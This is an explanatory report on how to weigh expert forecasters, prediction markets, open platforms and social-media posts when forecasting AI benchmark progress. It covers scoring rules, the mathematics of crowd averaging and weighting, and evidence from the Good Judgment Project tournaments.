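# Expert forecasters and crowd signals as guides to AI progress

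## The sources being compared and how forecasts are scored

Forecasts of AI progress are dated statements about what AI systems will be able to do, how widely people will use them, or what effects they will have. Governments, companies and researchers use these forecasts to plan. Some come from individuals with a published track record, panels of specialists, or public forecasting sites and betting markets. Readers have to infer others from discussions on forums and social media. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed the field for the research organization RAND and judged that its methods are at an early stage and that few past forecasts can be checked. People disagree about how to divide trust between a few forecasters who have proved accurate and a large crowd that anyone can join, and about whether online discussion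 deserves any trust. Settling this requires forecasts on the same questions and an agreed way of scoring them.

### One question, five sources

Many people tried to forecast the highest score any AI model would reach on FrontierMath by 31 December 2025. FrontierMath is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks graded in a fixed way so that people can compare AI models with one another and over time. The research group behind it keeps nearly all the problems private, so a model is unlikely to have been trained on them. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), a typical problem takes a specialist several hours. A model may reason at length and run computer code before it submits a short program that returns its answer. The score is the share of problems solved, with no partial credit. The problems are divided into tiers by difficulty, and the 2025 question covered the lower three.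 The best score was 40.7%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

A curated record lists dated forecasts by selected people alongside the outcomes, so readers can compute the forecasters' accuracy. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who studies AI timelines, registered forecasts for 2025 in an open survey on 13 December 2024 and later reviewed the results on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Her forecasts were too high for every benchmark except FrontierMath and far too low for AI companies' revenue, which she put at about $17 billion a year when the actual figure was $30.5 billion. Readers can take the direction of such past errors into account when they consider a forecaster's next forecast. Cotra's record for that year covered only eleven questions, which is a small sample.

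A panel of domain experts, people chosen for their knowledge of the subject, offers a spread of informed opinion. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) asked AI researchers, economists, industry staff and policy specialists the FrontierMath question in the summer of 2025. The median expert expected 31%. Panel members also gave a 25th and a 75th percentile, the values they thought the result had a one-in-four and a three-in-four chance of falling below. The experts' typical 75th percentile was 41.3%, so the outcome fell just inside their range. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters, generalists selected for top accuracy in earlier tournaments, mostly those of the Good Judgment Project.

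An open platform publishes the median forecast of anyone who chooses to take part. In February 2025, the page for Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025* (2024) showed a median of 65.7% from 15 forecasters. Another reading of the same question, with 22 forecasters, was 42.4%. The survey that Cotra had entered was also open to anyone, and its median was 40%.

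In a prediction market, people buy shares that pay out if an event happens, and the price of a share serves as a probability. In Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score by Dec 31*, traders bet play money on the best score on the benchmark's hardest tier by the end of 2026. In May 2026 they gave a 30% chance of a score in the 60s, a 27% chance of one in the 70s and a 4% chance of 90% or higher. Together, the prices give a probability distribution over scores, which changes whenever someone trades.

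Posts are another source of crowd signals. Late in 2025 a commenter under the Manifold market *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025* argued that existing models could reach 70%, given enough resources. Another replied that 70% was an upper bound, and that all the models' attempts added together had solved 57%. Neither comment gave a probability. Anyone who counts a week of such posts, or measures their enthusiasm, still has to turn that social signal into a forecast. These commenters were traders arguing over a published analysis, so their comments are probably better material than most of what a social media search would find.

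The sources can be compared only indirectly and shouldn't be ranked on these figures, because the forecasts date from different months and the forecasters saw different starting scores. People who answered the open survey early saw a best score of 2%, while those who answered after OpenAI announced its o3 model saw 24%, which was OpenAI's own figure. The expert panel answered half a year later, so it had less time left to forecast. It saw 19%, the best result that Murphy and colleagues could then take from Epoch AI.

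### Who takes part, and for what reward

| Source | Who gets in | States a probability? | Does anyone keep score? | Main reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curated record | People an editor picks, or who publish their own results | Usually | Yes, sometimes the forecasters themselves | A reputation for accuracy |
| Expert panel | Invited specialists | Yes | Yes, as outcomes arrive | Fees and accuracy prizes |
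| Open platform | Anyone who signs up | Yes | Yes | Rank, sometimes prizes |
| Prediction market | Anyone with a stake to bet | Through the price | Profit and loss do | Money or play money |
| Forum and social-media posts | Anyone who posts | Seldom | Rarely | Attention |

The first column matters because experts are not necessarily skilled forecasters. In *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) identify experts by their résumés and skilled forecasters by how well they have done where others rigorously tracked accuracy. Whether the two go together has to be measured. Murphy and colleagues chose which experts to invite based on citations, employers and conference papers, none of which measures forecasting accuracy.

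People who accept an invitation may also differ from those who decline. On the expert panel, 28% of respondents had ties to effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in AI risk, compared with 14% of invitees. Staff of leading AI companies made up 8% of respondents and 18% of invitees. Murphy and colleagues could measure both gaps because they had a list of invitees. Reweighting the answers to match that list barely changed the main results. An open platform has no such list, so nobody can tell who chose not to take part.

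The panel pays experts $2,000 for a full year of surveys, plus prizes for accuracy. Markets pay traders who bet correctly, but trading is concentrated in the subjects people like to bet on. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* put sports at 81% of monthly volume on the exchange Kalshi and 37% on its rival Polymarket. An AI question can therefore attract little trading even on a busy exchange. On social media, a startling claim can win its author readers the day it is posted, long before anyone could check it, and the author may lose little if it turns out to be wrong.

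### From a question to a score

Forecasts can be scored only on resolved questions, whose outcomes people can establish under rules fixed in advance. Good Judgment Open's *What will be a model's highest score as of 18 December 2026* (2026) has a good rule. The answer is whatever score on the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam the Center for AI Safety's public dashboard displays at about 5 p.m. Eastern time on that day. Manifold's rules for FrontierMath Tier 4 are much longer. They exclude results in which a grader picks the best of many attempts, cap the computing cost at what a human would charge for the same work, and name one person to make the final ruling. The length is justified because the 57% and the 40.7% above, both FrontierMath results from late 2025, differ in what counts as an attempt.

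Even careful resolution rules can fail. Metaculus annulled the FrontierMath Tier 4 part of *What will be the highest scores in these AI benchmarks before September*, a group of questions with 143 forecasters, so forecasts on that part earned no score. On an earlier version of the 2025 Manifold market, a commenter responsible for resolving it wrote that if the benchmark changed and scores on the original were unavailable, the resolution would have to rely on a best guess from public information.

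A forecast's horizon is the time between when it is made and when the question resolves. Questions with longer horizons are usually harder to forecast, and it takes longer to find out who was right.

Any forecaster should at least beat trend extrapolation, a mechanical forecast that continues the recent rate of change. For example, METR, an organization that tests AI models, measures a model's "50% time horizon" (unrelated to the horizon of a forecast), which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the model completes half the time. When Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR* (2025) opened, the record was 2 hours 17 minutes. If that figure doubles every D months, it will be 2.28 × 2^(12/D) hours after twelve months. A doubling time of seven months gives about 7.5 hours, and one of five months gives about 12. The calculation is quick and requires no knowledge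 of AI beyond the choice of D, though that choice accounts for nearly all the disagreement.

For yes-or-no questions the usual measure is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability p and the outcome o, where o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. The score is "proper", meaning that forecasters do best on average by stating what they believe. Someone who believes 80% and says so has an expected score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Saying 100% instead raises the expected score to 0.20, and saying 50% raises it to 0.25.

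Some papers, including Atanasov and Himmelstein's, report Brier scores on a scale from 0 to 2, where a 50% forecast scores 0.5. Halving these scores makes them comparable with those on the 0 to 1 scale. Atanasov and Himmelstein also average scores over every day a question is open, which rewards forecasters who reach the right answer early.

The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. It is always zero or negative, and closer to zero is better. If an event happens, a forecast of 80% scores −0.22 and a forecast of 20% scores −1.61. The logarithmic score differs from the Brier score mainly in penalizing confident mistakes more heavily. Metaculus describes a question about how AI forecasting bots would place in one of its own competitions. Its professional forecasters gave the event 0.7%, competing bots gave it 81%, and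 it happened. The professionals' Brier score was 0.99 and their logarithmic score was −4.96, compared with 0.04 and −0.21 for the bots. If the professionals had said 0.07%, their Brier score would barely have changed, since it cannot exceed 1, but their logarithmic score would have fallen to −7.26. One such miss can outweigh a long run of good forecasts. But it is weak evidence about skill, and those professionals had beaten the best custom bots in every previous season.

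Forecasters are calibrated if events happen as often as their stated probabilities imply, so about 80% of the things they call 80% likely occur. Cotra listed five tasks that she was about 80% sure AI would manage by the end of 2026 and, according to Planned Obsolescence, expected four of the five to come true. Five forecasts are too few to test her calibration, because even a perfectly calibrated person would get three or fewer right about 26% of the time if the tasks were independent. Calibration is also not enough to make forecasts useful, since someone who gives every question the same average rate can be well calibrated without showing which events are more likely. A useful forecaster also discriminates, giving higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that do not.

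### Why scores on different questions do not compare

Metaculus' *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026* drew 293 forecasters and resolved as No. A person who gave it 3% scored 0.0009. The best result was 40.7%, so if the threshold had been 40%, an excellent forecaster might well have said 50% and scored 0.25. That score is more than 250 times worse because the second question is harder to predict.

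People on open platforms also choose which questions to answer and when, so a low average score may come from picking easy questions or forecasting in a question's last week.

The simplest fix is to compare forecasters only with others who answered the same question. Atanasov and Himmelstein describe a standardized score, which takes a forecaster's Brier score on a question, subtracts the average for everyone who answered it, and divides by the standard deviation of those scores. A result of −1 means one standard deviation better than the group. They also describe item-response models, which come from educational testing and estimate each person's skill together with how much each question reveals about skill. A question that everyone gets right reveals little, just as an easy arithmetic problem cannot separate two strong students. Both methods need people who answered overlapping questions.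 A standardized score also depends on who else is in the group, so an average score among superforecasters indicates more skill than an average score among newcomers. Where two groups share no questions, statistical adjustment cannot do much, and the comparison stays indirect.

### Why AI is a hard case

Sarma and colleagues note that the field lacks the resolved forecasts needed to establish calibration, and that the milestone whose date people most want to know, AI matching humans across most valuable work, has no precedent. Election forecasters can look up earlier elections, while AI forecasters have short series of benchmark results, and skill at predicting those may or may not carry over to questions about 2040.

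Leading benchmarks also often saturate within two years of release, meaning the best models score so near the top that the test no longer separates them. In May 2026, Manifold traders gave a 4% chance to a Tier 4 score of 90% or more; OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* has since reported 98%. Benchmarks can change, too. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected or removed 42% of all FrontierMath problems because of errors, so scores from before and after that date do not measure quite the same thing.

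Companies also know things that forecasters do not. Cotra registered her FrontierMath forecast when the best public score was about 2%, and roughly a week later OpenAI announced 24%. Some people at the company presumably knew of that result while outsiders were still relying on the 2% figure. OpenAI had also paid for the benchmark's development and has exclusive access to part of it. A poor score on such a question may reflect a lack of inside information more than poor judgment. Inside knowledge sometimes reaches public sources. On the page for Manifold's *Best METR 50% Time Horizon in 2026*, a commenter reported an informal poll of about a dozen METR staff, who on average gave 68% to a time horizon above 16 hours by the end of 2026. The market price stood at 71%, but traders could read the poll, so the two figures may not be independent.

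AI is advancing so quickly that when a forecast was made can matter as much as who made it, and a mediocre forecaster writing in June may beat an excellent one who wrote in January. By Sarma and colleagues' count, four leading companies released major models within 25 days in late 2025. In a survey open from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the expert panel forecast the longest task that a model would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, and the median answer was 3.4 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) records that METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes before the survey had closed. Cotra made software forecasts in January 2026 and found them much too conservative a month later, in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*.

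## Theory: when a few skilled forecasters should outweigh a large crowd

Averaging forecasts cancels errors that differ from person to person but keeps errors that people share. So a crowd of thousands gains little from its size if its members read the same news and make the same mistakes. A short calculation shows how little it gains and how accurate a small group must be to do better.

### What averaging removes

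Suppose n people forecast a benchmark score. Each person's error is the sum of a bias b, which is the same for everyone on every question, and a random error that averages zero over many questions and has variance s² (the average of its square). People's random errors may be similar on any one question, for example because everyone has read the same article. The correlation r between two people's random errors measures this similarity, and is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always move together.

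To find the variance of the group's average, start with the sum of the n errors. Its variance is the n individual variances, s² each, plus a covariance of rs² for each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of people. Dividing a sum by n divides its variance by n², so:

variance of the average = (ns² + n(n − 1)rs²) / n² = s²(1 + (n − 1)r) / n

This equals rs² + (1 − r)s²/n. More people shrink only (1 − r)s²/n, so the variance falls toward rs² and no further. The squared bias comes on top, however large the group:

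mean squared error of the average = b² + s²(1 + (n − 1)r) / n

*When Is a Crowd Wise?* (Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues, 2014) gives a more general expression in which people may differ in bias, variance and weight. It reduces to this one when everyone is alike and the outcome is a fixed number.

In an example with invented values, 10,000 people post forecasts on social media. If errors are in units of ten percentage points and s² = 1, a typical poster misses by about ten points. With r = 0.3, the variance of the posters' average is 0.30, so the average typically misses by 5.5 points. The average of just 100 posters would have a variance of 0.307, so the other 9,900 add almost no accuracy.

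The average of five skilled forecasters with s² = 0.4 and r = 0.2 has a variance of 0.4 × 1.8 / 5 = 0.144, a typical error of 3.8 points. Even two of them, at 0.24, would beat the 10,000 posters, though one alone, at 0.40, would not. But if the five share a bias of 0.5, or five points, their mean squared error is 0.25 + 0.144 = 0.394, and the unbiased crowd is more accurate. The crowd becomes more accurate once the shared bias exceeds about 0.39. The comparison is also sensitive to r. If the posters' errors had a correlation of 0.1, their average would have a variance of 0.10 and would beat the five even if the five had no bias.

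Another way to express the limit is to ask how many independent people would do as well as the crowd. Setting s²/k equal to the variance above gives the effective number of forecasters:

k = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For the posters, k is 3.3, and it can never exceed 1/r. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and that the value of each additional source can drop very quickly. *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments* (Jacobs, 1995) extended the analysis to experts who state probabilities, and found an exact k in some cases and only bounds in others.

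Because r matters so much, adding a weaker forecaster who thinks differently can improve a crowd's forecast. Davis-Stober and colleagues found that a crowd gains most over its members when their errors are negatively correlated, so that one person tends to be too high when another is too low. This is rare in practice, because people who forecast the same thing mostly work from overlapping information. By their definition, a crowd is wise if its aggregate has a smaller expected squared error than a member picked at random, so a crowd can be wise without being very accurate. In a sports-betting experiment they reanalyzed, the members were biased and the crowd was not especially accurate, yet it still counted as wise.

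### The best weight for two sources

Nobody has to pick one group and discard the other. Let A be the mean squared error of the skilled group's average, B that of the crowd's average, and C the average product of the two groups' errors. If the skilled group gets weight w and the crowd gets 1 − w, then:

combined mean squared error = w²A + (1 − w)²B + 2w(1 − w)C

This is smallest where its slope is zero, that is, where 2wA − 2(1 − w)B + 2(1 − 2w)C = 0. Solving for w gives:

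w = (B − C) / (A + B − 2C)

When the groups' errors are independent and at least one group is unbiased, C is zero and the weight is B/(A + B). The skilled five should then get a weight of 0.300/0.444 = 0.68 if they have no bias, and 0.300/0.694 = 0.43 if they have a bias of 0.5. With that bias, they are clearly less accurate than the crowd, but they still get almost half the weight because their errors partly cancel the crowd's.

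| Weight on the skilled five | Mean squared error if they are unbiased | Mean squared error if they share a bias of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ignore the crowd) | 0.144 | 0.394 |
| 0.68 | 0.097 | 0.213 |
| 0.59 | 0.101 | 0.188 |
| 0.50 | 0.111 | 0.174 |
| 0.43 | 0.124 | 0.170 |
| 0 (ignore the five) | 0.300 | 0.300 |

It is generous to assume that the two groups' errors are independent. If the errors of the unbiased five and the crowd had a correlation of 0.5, the best weight on the five would rise to 0.83, and the combination would score 0.137, barely better than the five alone. At a correlation of about 0.69, the best weight on the crowd falls to zero, so even a fairly accurate crowd can add nothing if the skilled group already knows what the crowd knows.

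*Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) traces these "optimal" weights to a 1969 paper by Bates and Granger, who combined pairs of forecasts. With more than two sources, the weights come from the full table of variances and covariances. For twenty forecasters, that table has 20 variances and 190 covariances, all of which someone has to estimate from past errors.

### Why equal weights are hard to beat

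Wang and colleagues report that, across half a century of research, a plain average of forecasts has consistently done about as well as more sophisticated weighting, and often better. In the M4 forecasting competition, an equal-weight combination of statistical models came third on yearly data. Researchers call the plain average's success the forecast combination puzzle, because in theory the optimal weights cannot do worse than equal ones.

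The theory assumes that the errors are known, but in practice people estimate them from a limited record. In the table, someone who gives the five forecasters a weight of 0.68 because the forecasters' short record hides a bias ends up at 0.213, compared with 0.174 under equal weights. If the five are unbiased, the same weight improves on equal weights by only 0.014. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) credits Smith and Wallis (2009) with showing that an estimated weight is often further from the true optimum than an equal weight is, and Elliott (2011) with showing that the largest possible gain is often too small to make up for the estimation error.

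A record as short as Cotra's eleven questions for 2025 can make equally good forecasters look very different. Suppose two forecasters are equally skilled, with independent and normally distributed errors. After eleven questions, one will have a mean squared error at least twice the other's about 27% of the time. After 100 questions, this will happen less than once in a thousand times. Atanasov and Himmelstein advise tournament organizers to pose 100 or more questions, if they have the resources, before picking out the best 2% of forecasters.

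For AI, even the number of questions overstates the evidence. A strong model release can raise scores on a dozen benchmarks at once, so a forecaster who fails to anticipate it gets all of them wrong. The formula for the effective number of forecasters also applies to questions. If a forecaster's errors on eleven questions have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, those questions provide as much information about the forecaster's average error as about 1.8 independent ones.

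The puzzle also arises with human judges. In *Getting More Wisdom from the Crowd*, Huang, Broomell and Golman attribute the poor results of weighting judges to the same sampling error. Changing conditions make the problem worse, since weights fitted to last year's errors may not suit this year. Using only recent errors helps the weights adapt, but it leaves less data to estimate them from, which makes them noisier.

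*Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) offers a different explanation, based on how researchers test combinations. When two combinations use the same underlying models with different weights, random variation in the models can easily hide even a large difference due to the weights. On this account, better weights may exist that the usual tests would fail to detect. That weakens the case for equal weights in principle, but it is little help to someone with eleven resolved questions, who can't tell the better weights from the worse ones.

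*A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) gives a sufficient condition for equal weights to be optimal under a family of scoring rules that includes the Brier score. The condition is that all the forecasts are equally accurate on average and every pair differs by the same expected amount. This could roughly describe a single panel whose members nobody has a way to tell apart, but it poorly describes a panel of proven forecasters alongside an open crowd. A sensible compromise is to weight people equally within each group and use unequal weights only between groups, where there are fewer quantities to estimate.

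People who do want to use past accuracy can make the estimates sturdier. They can ignore the correlations and weight each source by one divided by its past mean squared error. Wang and colleagues cite comparisons, covering many data series, in which this did better than trying to account for the correlations. They can also shrink, meaning that they move the estimated weights part of the way toward equality:

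weight used = λ × equal weight + (1 − λ) × estimated weight

λ runs from 0, where the weights depend fully on the record, to 1, where the record has no effect. *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* (2026) chooses λ from the data after computing the optimal weights. Moving halfway from 0.68 toward 0.50 gives the table's weight of 0.59. This move raises the error by 0.004 if the five are unbiased and lowers it by 0.025 if they are biased.

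The right amount of shrinkage depends on the length of the record. *A Bayesian Framework for Combining Valuation Estimates* (2007) describes a method from 1986 that shifts the weights toward one half but still lets the data move them away from it. In Wang and colleagues' version, the user states how many past observations the starting assumption is worth. If that number is 40, ten resolved questions contribute a fifth of the estimated error structure and the starting assumption contributes the rest. With 160 resolved questions, the data contribute four fifths.

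### Choosing a small crowd

Picking the few most accurate people and averaging their forecasts equally is a cruder use of past accuracy, but it avoids estimating a weight for each person. Mannes, Soll and Larrick (2012) recommended well-chosen groups of three to six experts in *The Wisdom of Small Crowds*. In a later paper on "select crowds", they chose five after running simulations and analyzing 90 existing data sets.

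The variance formula shows why so few people are enough. Averaging reduces only the part of the variance that people do not share, (1 − r)s², and averaging n people divides that part by n. Five people therefore remove 80% of what averaging could ever remove, whatever the value of r, and going from five to fifty removes another 18%. If the sixth-best person is noticeably worse than the top five, including that person can easily add more error than the extra averaging removes. Choosing just one person gives up the whole benefit of averaging and relies on having identified the best. Davis-Stober and colleagues found that an aggregate is almost always preferable to the single best member, unless that member can be identified with certainty.

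Goldstein, McAfee and Suri, in *The Wisdom of Smaller, Smarter Crowds*, tested selection on a much larger scale with data from a fantasy soccer game. Each week, participants name one real footballer as captain, who earns double points. The study ranked 61,635 participants by their results in earlier seasons, then took the most popular captain among the top k as that group's choice. Copying a random participant's captains earned 212 points over the season, and following the whole crowd earned about 280. Every top-k group of 10,000 or fewer earned more than 300, a score that 93% of the individuals in the top 10,000 failed to reach. Giving the better participants more votes within a group raised scores only slightly.

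The best group size can be much larger than five. In a simple model by Goldstein and colleagues, people vote independently on a choice between two options. The best person is right 80% of the time, and each further person's edge over a coin flip is 2% smaller than the previous person's. Accuracy peaks at 61 voters and then declines, until a very large crowd does worse than the best person alone. Goldstein and colleagues also derive a rule for when to stop adding people. With k equally noisy voters, the group's accuracy depends on the sum of their edges divided by √k, so one more voter helps if that voter's edge is at least √(k² + k) − k times the average edge. For all but the smallest groups, this is about one half. If the members are right 70% of the time on average, their average edge is 20 percentage points, so a newcomer is worth adding if they are right at least about 60% of the time.

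Goldstein and colleagues give another reason to leave out weaker forecasters. The stronger forecasters may already have used the weaker ones' information. In a competition, they may even have relied on it too heavily, in which case the best weight on the weaker forecasters' estimates is negative.

A select crowd thus helps when people differ in skill, when their records are long enough to show it, and when selection doesn't gather people who make the same mistakes. Fantasy soccer has unusually long records, with 38 rounds a season and up to six earlier seasons, but experience and past rank still explained only 21–23% of the variation in scores. *Who Should Be the Captain This Week?* (Bhatt, Chen and colleagues, 2019) reports a contrary result from the same game. Crowds assembled for diverse views, using participants' social media, beat crowds made up of the top 10% or 20% by past performance.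 The two studies conflict less than they may seem to, since a select crowd whose members think alike has a high r, and a lower s² may not make up for it.

The evidence for selecting skilled forecasters is stronger in geopolitical forecasting. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) reports that small elite crowds were more accurate than ordinary crowds three times their size, both in prediction markets and when forecasters stated probabilities directly. Identifying the elite forecasters had taken thousands of participants and hundreds of questions over several years. Nobody has yet selected forecasters of AI progress on that scale.

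### Weighting people by what they add

Selecting by past accuracy ignores whether a person knows anything that the others do not. Budescu and Chen (2014), in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, measure this by scoring the crowd's average on each resolved question with and without that person. The person's contribution is how much including them improves the score, averaged over all the questions they answered. Budescu and Chen drop people whose contribution is zero or negative and weight the rest in proportion to their contributions.

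Suppose three people give an event a 30% chance, a fourth gives it 90%, and it happens. The average forecast is 45%, for a Brier score of 0.30. Without the fourth person, the average is 30%, for a score of 0.49, so the fourth person made a large positive contribution. If all four had said 90%, the fourth person would have been just as accurate but would have contributed nothing.

Budescu and Chen tested the method on 104 current-affairs questions from a public forecasting site, where 420 people had answered at least ten. They excluded the question being forecast when computing the weights. On the 0 to 1 scale, the plain average of the 420 had a mean Brier score of 0.163. Contribution weighting lowered it to 0.117, and an equal-weight average of the 220 positive contributors reached 0.135, so much of the gain came from choosing whom to include. Weighting all 420 by their own past scores alone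 gave 0.227, not much better than always saying 50%. On 90 later questions, with weights updated as outcomes came in, contribution weighting beat the plain average 71 times.

They then examined professional economists' forecasts for Europe. For inflation, an equal average of the top six contributors did best, which is close to the group size that Mannes and colleagues recommend. Groups of fewer than three did worse than everyone together. For economic growth, neither the plain nor the weighted average beat a forecast that gave every possible range equal probability. The economists had little useful knowledge about growth nine months ahead, so weighting their forecasts could not help much.

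Contribution weighting requires that the same people have answered many resolved questions and that some of them know something the rest do not. For AI, the long record is the harder requirement to meet. A person can earn a high contribution from one lucky disagreement with the crowd, and such luck is presumably common when a single company announcement can settle a question.

### Averaging probabilities and extremizing

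Yes-or-no questions also require a choice of how to average the forecasts. A plain average of 99% and 50% is 74.5%. Another method converts each probability p into log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), averages those, and converts the result back to a probability. This gives 91%, because the difference between 99% and 90% is much larger in log odds than the difference between 50% and 59%. Budescu and Chen mention averaging log odds among the standard ways of pooling opinions.

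Averaging log odds helps when people state extreme probabilities only because they have strong evidence, but hurts when they do so out of carelessness or bravado. A single answer of 100% has infinite log odds and makes the whole average 100%, so anyone who uses this method on an open crowd has to cap the answers first or use the median instead, which a few extreme answers barely change.

Either kind of average can still be too cautious. Suppose three people would each give an event 50% without any evidence, and each then finds a separate piece of evidence that raises the probability to 70%. Both averages are 70%, but someone who had seen all three pieces would multiply the odds, 7/3 × 7/3 × 7/3 = 12.7, and say 93%. Extremizing corrects for this by multiplying the average log odds by a factor greater than 1, which pushes the result away from 50%. The right factor here is 3. If the three people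 had all read the same article, the right factor would be 1 and the answer would stay at 70%.

Between these cases, the factor depends on how much the forecasters' evidence overlaps. Assume that everyone starts from 50% and has equally strong evidence, with normally distributed noise that has a correlation of r between any two people. The correct factor then equals the effective number of forecasters, n / (1 + (n − 1)r). For a large crowd with r = 0.3, the factor is 3.3, which turns an average of 70% into 94%.

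Atanasov and colleagues list extremizing, weighting by accuracy, and dropping old forecasts among the techniques known to improve polls of forecasters. But extremizing too much can greatly reduce accuracy. If the true probability is 70% and the extremized forecast is 93%, the expected Brier score is 0.26, which is worse than forecasting 50%. Over-extremizing can happen when forecasters share more evidence than the person applying the formula assumed, or when they were already overconfident.

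Extremizing also has to start from the probability that forecasters shared before they saw any evidence. Suppose everyone agrees that an AI milestone has a 10% chance, and three people then each find separate evidence that triples the odds. Each of them forecasts 25%. Together their evidence implies 75%, but extremizing away from 50% with a factor of 3 would turn 25% into less than 4%. On questions about unprecedented AI milestones, people may not agree on a starting probability.

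### The missing numbers for AI

Using the theory to decide which group to trust on AI requires estimates of b, s² and r from data. Estimates from elections, inflation or soccer may not carry over, and the AI forecasts alone aren't enough to calculate them. When a panel's answers fall close together, the members may all be accurate or may all be making the same mistake, and we can't tell which until we know the outcomes.

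Estimating r requires forecasts by the same people on many resolved questions, ideally questions that do not all depend on the same few model releases. Social media posts are harder to use because few of them state a probability. People who copy one another's posts will also have a higher r than people who forecast alone, but experiments are needed to measure how much higher.

A group may also be biased in different directions on different kinds of question. Cotra's errors for 2025 mostly ran in opposite directions for benchmarks and revenue, so no single value of b would describe them. If experts and the crowd share a bias, no choice of weights will reduce b². Subtracting the past bias from the next forecast would reduce it, provided that the bias hasn't changed since it was measured. The few scored panels on AI questions offer some measurements of bias.

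## Tournament studies of who forecasts well and how to find them

The longest scored records of individual forecasters come from tournaments about world politics and economics, where thousands of people answered questions from the same list for years. Those records are long enough to separate skill from luck. Researchers can also use them to check whether something else, such as an intelligence test or a résumé, could have identified the good forecasters sooner.

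### The Good Judgment Project

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, ran a forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015. Schoemaker and Tetlock's *Superforecasting* (2016) reports that more than 25,000 forecasters made well over a million predictions, on questions such as whether Greece would leave the eurozone. Five university-based teams competed to produce the most accurate forecasts. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, did so well that IARPA stopped funding the other teams after the second year, according to Luckbox's *The Superforecasters*.

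*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) describes the project's first two years. Entrants needed a bachelor's degree and had to take about two hours of psychological and political knowledge tests. Their average age was 36, 83% were men, and almost two thirds had some postgraduate training, so even the project's ordinary forecasters were an unusual group. In the first year, the project randomly assigned each person to training in probability, training in imagining scenarios, or no training. It also randomly assigned them to work alone, to work alone but see what others believed, or to work in a team of about 15 who talked on a website. Because assignment was random, differences in accuracy between the groups can be attributed to the training and the teamwork. Probability training and teams both made people more accurate. The training taught them to look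 up how often similar events had happened before, to average several estimates, and to watch for wishful thinking.

Each season lasted about nine months and produced between 85 and 147 resolved questions, half of which stayed open for less than about 82 days. The project scored every forecaster every day, carrying an old forecast forward until the person changed it. Someone who skipped a question received a typical score for their group, so skipping hard questions brought little advantage. At the end of the season, the project ranked everyone by average Brier score, or by play-money earnings for those it had assigned to prediction markets. Based on rank alone, it invited the top 2% of each group to become superforecasters, and it put most of them in teams together the next season.

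In *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues credit the project's wins to this talent spotting, the training, the ordinary and elite teams, and the algorithms that combined the forecasts.

### Whether the best stayed the best

The top 2% of any large group will have impressive records, even if nobody has any skill. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) uses the example of chimps throwing darts. Suppose 2,000 chimps answer ten yes-or-no questions at random. About 20 of them will get nine or ten right, which would look like skill to anyone who saw only the results. The next year those 20 chimps will average five out of ten, like the rest. Luck produces less impressive scores over 100 questions, where the top 2% of chimps would get only about 60 right.

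In *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (2015), Mellers and colleagues report that superforecasters' accuracy stayed high for two years in a row, over hundreds of questions. If they had only been lucky, it would have fallen back toward the average. According to Slate Star Codex, about 70% of the first year's superforecasters were still superforecasters in the second. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* gives a correlation of 0.65 between one year's accuracy and the next across all the project's forecasters.

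The 70% is higher than a correlation of 0.65 implies. If both years' results were normally distributed, only about 27% of one year's top 2% would make the top 2% again. The elite teams probably explain some of the gap. Their members were more likely than other forecasters to share relevant news and question one another, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters*, so they had better working conditions as well as more skill. It may also have been easier to stay in the elite group than to get in, since Atanasov and colleagues describe a rule under which people kept their elite status unless they dropped out or asked to leave. The 70% therefore overstates how well one good year, by itself, predicts another.

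Atanasov and colleagues also followed forecasters who never reached the top 2%. Among those who gave probabilities, ranks in successive seasons correlated at 0.37 for one pair of seasons and 0.44 for the next. Leaving out the very best forecasters lowers these figures somewhat because it narrows the range of skill. Among market traders the correlations were only 0.25 and 0.18, presumably because a single large bet can greatly raise or lower a trader's rank. Even so, traders who had reached the top 2% did as well as other new superforecasters once they all gave probabilities in the same kind of team. There were only 21 such traders, so a modest difference could have gone unnoticed.

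### Small elite crowds against larger ones

By the fourth season, the project had enough superforecasters to fill both a prediction market and a set of teams. Atanasov and colleagues compared each group with a larger crowd of ordinary forecasters using the same system. All four crowds forecast the same 136 questions. The scores below use a 0 to 1 scale, so they are half the published values.

| System | Elite crowd | Ordinary crowd | Reduction in Brier score | Cohen's d |
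|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction market | 0.087 (122 people) | 0.108 (404 people) | 20% | 0.16 |
| Team polls | 0.078 (139 people) | 0.102 (430 people) | 23% | 0.15 |

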